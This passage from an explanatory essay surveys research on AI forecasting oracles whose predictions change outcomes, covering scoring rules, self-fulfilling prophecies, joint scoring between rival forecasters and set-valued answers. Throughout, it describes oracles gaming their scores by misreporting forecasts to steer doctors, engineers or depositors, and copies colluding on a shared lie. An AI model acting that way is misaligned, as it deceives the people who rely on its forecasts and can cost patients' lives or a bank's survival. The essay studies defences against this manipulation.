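for which g′ = e^(Kp) and g″ = Ke^(Kp). The ratio is 1/K at every p, so the error is at most L/K. The table shows what each rule does in the running example.

| Scoring rule | Best report | True probability after publication | Error | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Exponential, K = 10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
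| Exponential, K = 100 | 0.61 | 0.605 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The exponential rule achieves this by penalizing the same error far more at some probabilities than at others. With K = 100, the penalty for a miss of a given size is about 17 million times larger when the true probability is two thirds than when it is one half. Suppose Alice rescales this rule so that every score lies between 0 and 1. If the true probability stays at 0.6, an oracle that reports 0.5 then loses about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ points, compared with 0.01 under squared error. That loss is too small for a learning algorithm to detect, and even the faintest leftover motive would outweigh it.

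Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a small guaranteed error has uneven stakes, so a different curve would not help. This holds even if we only compare probabilities between a quarter and three quarters. The unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Alice also needs to know a limit on L to choose K, so she needs some idea of how strongly people will react.

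### Three or more outcomes

With three outcomes, even an impractical rule can't make the error as small as Alice likes. A forecast is now a point in a triangle, and g is a bowl-shaped surface above it. The oracle can now misreport sideways, along a contour of equal height, as well as uphill or downhill. How much score the oracle loses by misreporting sideways depends on how sharply the contour bends, and a contour around a large part of the triangle can't bend sharply everywhere. Where it is nearly straight, people might react to a sideways misreport by moving the true probabilities uphill, in which case the oracle gains more than it loses.

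The theorem still allows good accuracy. When influence is weak, the proof shows only that the worst-case error, measured as straight-line distance in the triangle, is at least about 0.013L. For squared error, the worst case is at most 0.82L, so the best rule could be much more accurate than squared error. The theorem also applies to the total of three separate yes-or-no scores if the three reports have to sum to 1, because that total is itself a proper rule for three outcomes.

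To see what errors might be typical, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions for five outcomes and searched for the best report under squared error. They abandoned 52 searches that ran for more than two minutes. In the remaining 948 cases, the average error was 0.100 and the median was 0.076, which is like moving about five percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The error exceeded 0.05 in more than half of these cases and 0.10 in more than a quarter.

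The strength of the oracle's influence correlated only weakly with the error (0.31). The position of the self-consistent forecast mattered slightly more, and errors were larger when that forecast was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances. Because these functions are arbitrary, the figures show that large errors are easy to produce, but not how often real forecasts would have them.

### The scoring rule chooses the bank's fate

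The newspaper's forecast of a bank run has three self-consistent values, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected score at any self-consistent forecast is g(p). Because g curves upwards, the middle value, 0.6, cannot score best under any strictly proper rule. Under squared error, the expected penalty is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.24 at 0.6.

But the AI doesn't have to choose a self-consistent forecast. If it announces that a run is certain, the response function gives a run probability of 0.946, and the expected penalty is only 0.054. Its best low forecast is about 0.03, which leads to a run probability of about 0.08 and an expected penalty of 0.078. So it announces that a run is certain, and the bank very probably fails.

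The exponential rule makes the AI nearly honest but no less dangerous. With K = 100, the AI reports 0.92, and the true probability is then 0.91. It picks the forecast that leads to panic because this g rises with p. The mirror image, g(p) = e^(−Kp)/K, has the same error bound but leads the AI to report 0.09, with a true probability of 0.10. The choice between the two functions therefore determines whether depositors panic, even if an editor makes it for technical reasons.

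### Training that holds the outcome fixed

So far the oracle has taken its influence into account when maximizing its score. Treutlein and Hudson study oracles that fit their forecasts to the outcome without trying to influence it. The standard for such an oracle is *performative stability*. This condition has the same form as Fallenstein's for the tennis predictor, and under a strictly proper rule the forecasts that meet it are again the self-consistent ones. In the slope formula, the oracle ignores the term f′(p)g′(p) and follows only g″(p)(f(p) − p), which moves its forecast towards the true probability, f(p).

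One way to reach a stable forecast is to retrain repeatedly. Alice publishes a forecast, observes how often such events happen, and publishes that frequency as her next forecast. This converges whenever the slope of f stays between -1 and 1, as in the running example. In the bank run, the slope is about 1.2 at 0.6, so retraining moves the forecasts away from 0.6, as happened with the chain of oracles.

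Moving the forecast in small steps toward the latest frequency is more reliable than jumping straight to it. If each extra 10 points in a warning made people cut the danger by 15 points, jumping would overshoot further with each retraining, but small enough steps would still converge if the forecast started near the fixed point.

Where those steps lead depends on how the algorithm calculates them. In the running example, gradient descent that treats the outcome as given moves towards 0.6. A policy-gradient method, the kind of reinforcement learning that recent forecasting projects use, makes forecasts that scored well more likely, so it moves towards 1.0.

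*No-regret learning* is another way to get honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the oracle's total score over many rounds with the score of the best forecasts for the outcomes that actually occurred. In the running example, an oracle that always announces 1.0 scores 0.04 points a round less than 0.8 would have scored on the same outcomes. An oracle that always announces 0.6 has no such shortfall, although it scores lower than the one that announces 1.0. Under some technical conditions, the average shortfall goes to zero if and only if the average error does. The comparison must use the outcomes that followed the oracle's own forecasts, because 1.0 would again score best if the alternative forecasts were allowed to affect the outcomes.

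A prediction market can also weaken the incentive. Suppose each trader receives a score for its own forecast, while the public sees only the average. A trader with a tenth of the weight has a tenth of the influence but bears the full penalty for inaccuracy. Under squared error in the running example, two equal traders would both report 0.70, and ten would report 0.61. This assumes that each trader treats the others' forecasts as fixed, but ten copies of one oracle might act together. A single dominant trader could also distort the price.

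Even an honest market price can influence events. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that public prices are most likely to be self-fulfilling when there is no strong competing signal, such as polls or expert consensus. They are more likely to be self-defeating when a favourite's supporters think victory is inevitable and stay at home. The paper's figures on interest-rate markets are weaker evidence of such influence, because they show a price reacting to news. The implied chance of a June 2024 rate cut fell from about 50 to 19.4 per cent in a day after an inflation report.

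### Scoring two outcomes at once

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose subtracting an estimate of the outcome's variance from the squared-error penalty, so that the oracle gains nothing by reducing it. This requires at least two independent outcomes under the same published forecast. With exactly two yes-or-no outcomes, y₁ and y₂, their formula simplifies to a penalty of

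(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

The expected value of this product is (f(p) − p)², with no variance term. In the running example it is 0 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.04 for a forecast of 1.0, so the honest forecast has the lower expected penalty. In the bank run, all three self-consistent forecasts have an expected penalty of zero, so the oracle no longer has a reason to prefer the extremes.

This method is probably the most direct answer to the 2023 theorems, and it works by changing what information the scorer may use. A hospital could use it for two similar patients with the same published risk score. It can't be used for next month's share price, which happens only once and leaves the scorer no second outcome to compare. The two outcomes must also be independent. If the forecast makes them move in opposite directions, perhaps because two patients compete for one bed, their negative covariance lowers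 the expected penalty, so the oracle can again benefit from manipulating the outcomes.

The same paper considers forecasts conditional on how people react. No single published number is right for the dam, but the pair "0.9 without reinforcement, 0.1 with it" is right whatever the engineers do. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the reaction named in the question. That condition is harder to guarantee for a patient's recovery, since a gloomy forecast might harm the patient in ways other than by changing the choice of treatment.

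Even then, ordinary proper rules can reward lying. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one option succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and someone picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the oracle forecasts honestly, the person picks the first option and the expected squared-error penalty is 0.25. If it instead gives the first option a 0.2 chance, the person picks the second and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The person never tries the first option and so never discovers the lie. Boeken and colleagues prove that practically no ordinary scoring rule can prevent this for every way people might react.

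### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A self-consistent forecast is accurate once people have reacted to it, but it may be far from the probability the event would have had without a forecast. Suppose people always react by making the event slightly less likely than forecast, so that a forecast of p gives it a probability of f(p) = 0.99p. The only self-consistent forecast is then 0, even if the event would have had a 0.4 chance with no forecast. Each reaction is small, but repeated retraining would move the forecast from 0.4 towards 0.

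The problem is more worrying in medicine. Suppose a patient survives an illness with probability 0.5 if doctors operate and 0.1 if they don't, and the doctors operate only if the forecast chance of survival is at least 0.3. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 are both self-consistent. The expected squared error is 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so an oracle that maximizes its score reports 0.1 and the patient goes without the operation. This forecast is honest by the standard of self-consistency, and the oracle's records would also look good, because patients with low forecasts would die more often.

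*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that hospitals can't rule out this kind of harm by checking how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients once it is in use. A beneficial model may score worse on that test, because it helps doctors save some of the patients it marked as high-risk. The paper also proves that if a model's risk estimates are correct both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not improved treatment decisions. Either the doctors kept treating patients as before, or they changed treatment only where it made no difference.

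One response is to reward the oracle for good results as well as accuracy. In the example with two options, Boeken and colleagues would give the oracle one point for a success, plus a smaller bonus for accuracy. If the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − squared error), the oracle earns an average of 0.65 points for honest forecasts and about 0.41 for the lie. The bonus must be smaller than the difference between the options' expected results, or the oracle might again prefer the more predictable option. This works only when everyone agrees on what counts as success.

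Treutlein and Hudson prefer an oracle that holds the outcome fixed to one that maximizes its score. The first reports what it believes and doesn't choose among self-consistent forecasts to serve a goal of its own. Which self-consistent forecast it reaches depends on where training starts and how the search proceeds. Treutlein and Hudson still warn that this search could itself lead to bad outcomes, and they think the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence.

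## Two designs without erasure

A conditional forecast, such as "0.9 without reinforcement, 0.1 with it", stays correct whatever the engineers decide, but a single oracle can still raise its score by misreporting one of the numbers to influence the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates the problem with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 0.7. For one type of patient, the true chance is 0.9 without extra care and 0.2 with it. If the oracle must give a single number under squared error, its best answer is 0.7. The patient then gets no extra care, and the expected penalty is 0.13. Any forecast high enough to bring extra care has an expected penalty above 0.4.

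Asking for both numbers doesn't help. Suppose the unit picks whichever option has the lower forecast risk of death. If the oracle forecasts honestly, the unit gives extra care and the oracle's expected penalty is 0.16. If the oracle claims that 95 per cent of these patients die despite extra care, the unit withholds it and the expected penalty falls to 0.09, because the patient's death is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a decision maker relies on one forecaster and always takes the best-looking option. A rule that favoured survival over death might work, but the designer would have to say how good every possible outcome is.

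### Paying for the lead over a rival

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and pay each one for its lead over the others. If sᵢ is forecaster i's score under an ordinary strictly proper rule, its joint score is

Sᵢ = sᵢ − (the average of the other forecasters' scores).

With two forecasters, A and B, the joint scores are s_A − s_B and s_B − s_A, which always add up to zero. Let q be the true chance of death under the option that the unit chooses, and let a and b be the two forecasts for that option. Under squared error, A's expected score is

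−[(a − q)² + q(1 − q)] + [(b − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (b − q)² − (a − q)².

The variance, q(1 − q), cancels. Withholding care makes the patient's outcome more predictable, but this helps A and B equally, so neither gains a lead.

The unit also needs a way to combine conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, the unit takes the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option that looks best. The theorem assumes two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities, and a decision maker with consistent preferences. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, so no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker chooses the option they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that option are honest.

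The proof relies on the fact that an honest forecaster never expects a score below zero, since no rival can be more accurate. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium every forecaster expects exactly zero. But any lie that changes the decision gives some forecaster a way to expect more than zero. If A and B both claim a 0.95 chance of death with extra care, the unit withholds it. B can then switch to 0.2, which leads the unit to give extra care, and B expects to win by 0.75², or about 0.56 points. If A instead claims a 0.1 chance of death without extra care, B can truthfully say 0.9 and expect to win by 0.8², or 0.64 points.

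Hudson also proves that only joint scores of this kind can give the guarantee without favouring particular outcomes, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident. The guarantee is weaker for forecasts about options that the decision maker rejects, because no outcome tests them. A decision maker who needs these forecasts to be honest too can occasionally choose at random among the options they find acceptable. An earlier method required some chance of taking every option, including disastrous ones.

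Many people would rather average conflicting forecasts than ignore the less favourable ones. Averaging works with two forecasters, given fairly standard preferences, but it can fail with three. Suppose two treatments have death rates of 0.2 and 0.3, and all three forecasters claim that the better treatment always kills. A forecaster who changes its predictions alone can lower the better treatment's average death rate only to 0.67 and raise the other's only to 0.53, so the decision doesn't change. Two forecasters acting together could change the decision and gain at the third's expense. Hudson notes that averaging is again guaranteed to work if forecasters can form such alliances.

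The options must also be specific enough, because a diner who asks only about restaurants might still choose a cheap dish because of a forecast. Listing every dish at every restaurant makes a long list, but Hudson shows that the decision maker can repeatedly split the list in half and ask which half to keep. A million options then take about 20 comparisons.

The theorem is about conditional forecasts, but the same cancellation helps with a single published number. In the running example, the event has probability 0.3 + 0.5p after people read the forecast p. Suppose they read the average of two forecasts. Two traders with separate squared-error scores would both report 0.70. If each is paid for its lead instead, and B reports 0.6, then A's expected score for reporting x is

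−0.5(x − 0.6)².

A does best by reporting 0.6 too, which is the self-consistent forecast.

### Training against a rival

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks. Each problem had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences was more likely to take actions whose forecast outcomes it preferred. Hudson let the training algorithm calculate how each change in the forecasts would alter the decision, so that a network could learn to manipulate that decision.

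One network trained on its own score. Another trained against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. A third used random dropout to produce two slightly different forecasts and trained each against the other. The first network became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose briefly and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving from that point. The other two became more accurate by both measures, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

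In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Training against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the influence from the training calculation. This is expected, because an identical copy ties whatever the decision, so only changes in accuracy affect the score. Training with two slightly different forecasts removed manipulation faster and more completely than removing the influence did, though its advantage over the identical copy was not statistically significant. The main findings also held with squared error, with averaged forecasts and with more than two forecasters. These results all come from one artificial setting where the training algorithm treated the rival's forecast as fixed.

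### Collusion, copies and unequal knowledge

A more capable forecaster might realize that its copy will give the same answer it does. Its expected lead over the copy is then zero whatever it says. The score therefore gives it no reason to be honest or to manipulate, and any other motive, however weak, would determine its answer.

Forecasters can't increase their total score by colluding, because the total is always zero. But if A and B both want the unit to withhold care for some outside reason, they can agree on the same lie and lose nothing. This includes lies about the chosen option, which an ordinary proper score would penalize. The main protection is that either forecaster could win 0.56 points by breaking the agreement, which might tempt them if they are unrelated but not if they are copies of each other. Adding an honest third forecaster would help if the unit uses the most favourable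 forecasts. The unit would then give extra care, the honest forecaster would win 0.56 points, and A and B would each lose 0.28.

Unequal knowledge can bring back the incentive to manipulate even without collusion. Suppose A knows that the patient's chance of death is 0.9 without extra care and 0.2 with it, while B honestly forecasts 0.4 and 0.5. If A is honest, the unit gives extra care and A expects to win by 0.09, the square of B's error. If A instead claims 0.6 with extra care, the most favourable forecasts become 0.4 without extra care and 0.5 with it, so the unit withholds the care. B's forecast is then wrong by 0.5, and A expects to win by 0.25. A gains by steering the unit towards the option where B's forecast is less accurate, which raises the patient's chance of dying from 0.2 to 0.9.

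Hudson lists unequal knowledge as a topic for further theoretical work, and notes that the forecasts produced by dropout disagreed without becoming dishonest. This is only mildly reassuring, because those disagreements were random differences within one network. Two companies' oracles might have lasting gaps in their knowledge, and each might learn where the other's gaps are.

### Answering with a set of probabilities

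People consult an oracle in order to act on what it tells them, so Heitzig is less concerned that it influences them than that it chooses among possible outcomes. Suppose a founder's startup has a 0.1 chance of success if the oracle forecasts 0.1, and a 0.9 chance if it forecasts 0.9. Both forecasts are correct, so an oracle that picks one is deciding the company's future. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise warns that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. As a remedy, Heitzig proposes that the oracle give a range, which is a special case of giving a set of probabilities.

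Let C be the set the oracle reports, and let f(C) be the true probability of the event after people read the report. When C has one member, f is the ordinary response function. An oracle that reports the empty set, ∅, is in effect declining to answer.

We might ask only that f(C) belong to C. But for the founder, the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass this test and neither contains the other, so the oracle would still have to choose. The whole range from 0 to 1 also passes, whatever the question. Heitzig therefore asks for more. Someone who reads C might narrow it down to some part of C and act on that part alone, so the answer should cover the result of every such narrowing and nothing else. Define

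F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ is a part of C, including ∅ and C itself}.

The answer must satisfy F(C) = C.

Enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because the larger set still has all of C's parts. F is therefore a *monotone* operator, however people react to the answers. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a monotone operator on a collection of sets like this one always has a fixed point that lies inside all the others. The oracle reports this *least fixed point*.

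We can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. In the dam example, the dam fails with probability 0.9 unless the engineers reinforce it, which they do if the forecast is at least 0.5. Without an answer they leave it alone, so the first step gives {0.9}. Engineers who read 0.9 reinforce the dam, which lowers the probability to 0.1, so the second step gives {0.1, 0.9}. Whatever part of this set they act on, they either reinforce the dam or don't, so a third step adds nothing. The set is therefore self-consistent, even though no single forecast for the dam is. But the engineers can't tell from the set which number goes with which decision, so a conditional forecast would be more useful to them.

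### From 0.4 to 0.6

Sets with many scattered members are awkward to publish, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be intervals. This version fills in any gaps at each step. In the running example, the event has probability 0.4 without an answer, and the steps give

0.4, then 0.4 to 0.5, then 0.4 to 0.55, then 0.4 to 0.575,

and so on towards 0.4 to 0.6. If the oracle rounds the ends outwards to two decimals, it reaches 0.40 to 0.60 in six steps.

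Heitzig's proof that the interval always reaches a self-consistent forecast assumes that the response function is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises. It also assumes that people's reaction to a set lies within the range of their reactions to its individual members. The running example meets the first assumption, and it meets the second if, for example, people react to an interval as they would to its midpoint.

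The interval does not quite satisfy the original equation, F(C) = C. People who act on any number from 0.4 to 0.6 bring about a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. Only the empty set leads to 0.4, and nothing leads to the values between 0.4 and 0.5, which are in the answer only because the interval version fills gaps. Without that step, and if people act on the highest number they read, the answer would be the list 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, and its limit, 0.6. Anyone who reads "0.4 to 0.6" should therefore expect the true probability to be in the upper half of the range.

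The interval also depends on how people react when the oracle declines to answer. If that alarms them so much that the probability becomes 0.9, the interval is 0.6 to 0.9.

In the bank run, as with the chain of oracles, the starting point determines which self-consistent forecast the interval reaches. If the chance of a run when the oracle gives no answer is 0.59, the answer is 0.1 to 0.59, but if that chance is 0.61, the answer is 0.61 to 0.9. An oracle with a slight preference between these answers could switch from the calming one to the alarming one by misstating its estimate by 0.02. The rule removes the oracle's free choice between answers, but the estimates it uses still need protection. Heitzig's alternative is to give the smallest interval that includes every self-consistent forecast, which is 0.1 to 0.9 for the bank. This is harder to manipulate but gives depositors very little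 information. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

### Forecasts in the Scientist AI programme

Heitzig presents the rule as a possible component of Scientist AI, which the research organization LawZero is developing. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to understand the world without preferring any outcome. Its training data attribute claims to their sources. For example, they record that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, and the system has to estimate separately whether it does. One component, which Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor, only estimates probabilities. They propose to train it on fixed data.

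To handle forecasts that affect outcomes, the developers would ask the Predictor, for many values of q, how likely an event would be if the Predictor output q. In the running example, the right reply is 0.3 + 0.5q. The Predictor learns the response function without choosing what to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate replies to such questions is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

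A separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a self-consistent forecast, and if it finds several, it chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm. For the bank, it would publish 0.1. If there is no self-consistent forecast, it can publish the forecast with the smallest mismatch. For the dam, that forecast is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 once the engineers have read it.

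The Scaffold also withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of harm too far above the odds without a forecast. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.55 without a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 0.9 would multiply the odds of a run by about seven, so a strict limit would block it. This check assumes that withholding the forecast is the safe option.

Heitzig's rule could replace the Scaffold's choice among self-consistent forecasts, although the Scaffold would then have to publish a set. Fornasiere and colleagues had already suggested choosing the forecast that "commits the least about the future". With Heitzig's rule, nobody has to define harm, but it may publish 0.65 to 0.9 about a bank that a forecast of 0.1 would have saved. Choosing by harm seems better for a bank run, which almost everyone wants to avoid, and Heitzig's rule for an election, where people disagree about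 which result would be harmful.

Choosing each published forecast carefully may not be enough if a predictor can steer events through a long series of them. Bengio and colleagues consider a number that moves up or down by one at each step. When the published forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75, the chance of moving up equals that forecast. Every forecast in this range is self-consistent, so a predictor could push the number towards any value. A predictor that treated mirror-image situations alike could not push it towards every value. If it forecast a 0.7 chance of moving up from −3, it would have to forecast a 0.3 chance of moving up from 3. At zero it would have to forecast 0.5, so it could not push the number towards 5 from every starting point. It could still push the number towards zero from both sides, because that plan is its own mirror image. The ideal target of training has this symmetry,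 but a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the symmetry only of the training process, which must not favour one mirror image over the other.

### What each design asks people to trust

The designs give different answers in the running example, and those answers need different kinds of evidence:

| Design | Published answer | What the answer describes | Does it need hidden answers? |
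|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.4 | The event's chance if nobody reads the forecast | Yes, for every score |
| Joint scoring | 0.6 | The event's chance after people read the forecast | No |
| Set of probabilities | 0.4 to 0.6 | The chance without an answer and the self-consistent forecast, with the gap filled in | Not to calculate it, but some to check the 0.4 |

A supplier who plans around the event can use the 0.6 directly. The range contains more information, but people could easily misread it. A range of 0.4 to 0.6 usually means the forecaster is unsure, but here the forecaster may know both ends exactly, and the width shows how much the answer itself affects the event's probability.

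Joint scoring can apply to every published forecast, so the expected penalty for an error isn't multiplied by a small chance of erasure. But Alice has to trust that the forecasters are real competitors with similar knowledge, and she has to follow the decision rule she announced. Erasure needs only one oracle, but Armstrong's design requires Alice to keep the answer secret and prevent the oracle from influencing the random draw.

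The response function is the hardest thing to trust with Heitzig's sets. Each time the oracle publishes an answer, Alice learns what happened after that answer, but not what would have happened after any other. She can score the Predictor's estimate for the published answer in the ordinary way, but this doesn't test its estimates for the others. One of those is its estimate for when no answer is published, which is the starting point of the construction. Alice could test that estimate by occasionally withholding the answer at random and recording what happens, which is very close to what Armstrong's scrubber does.
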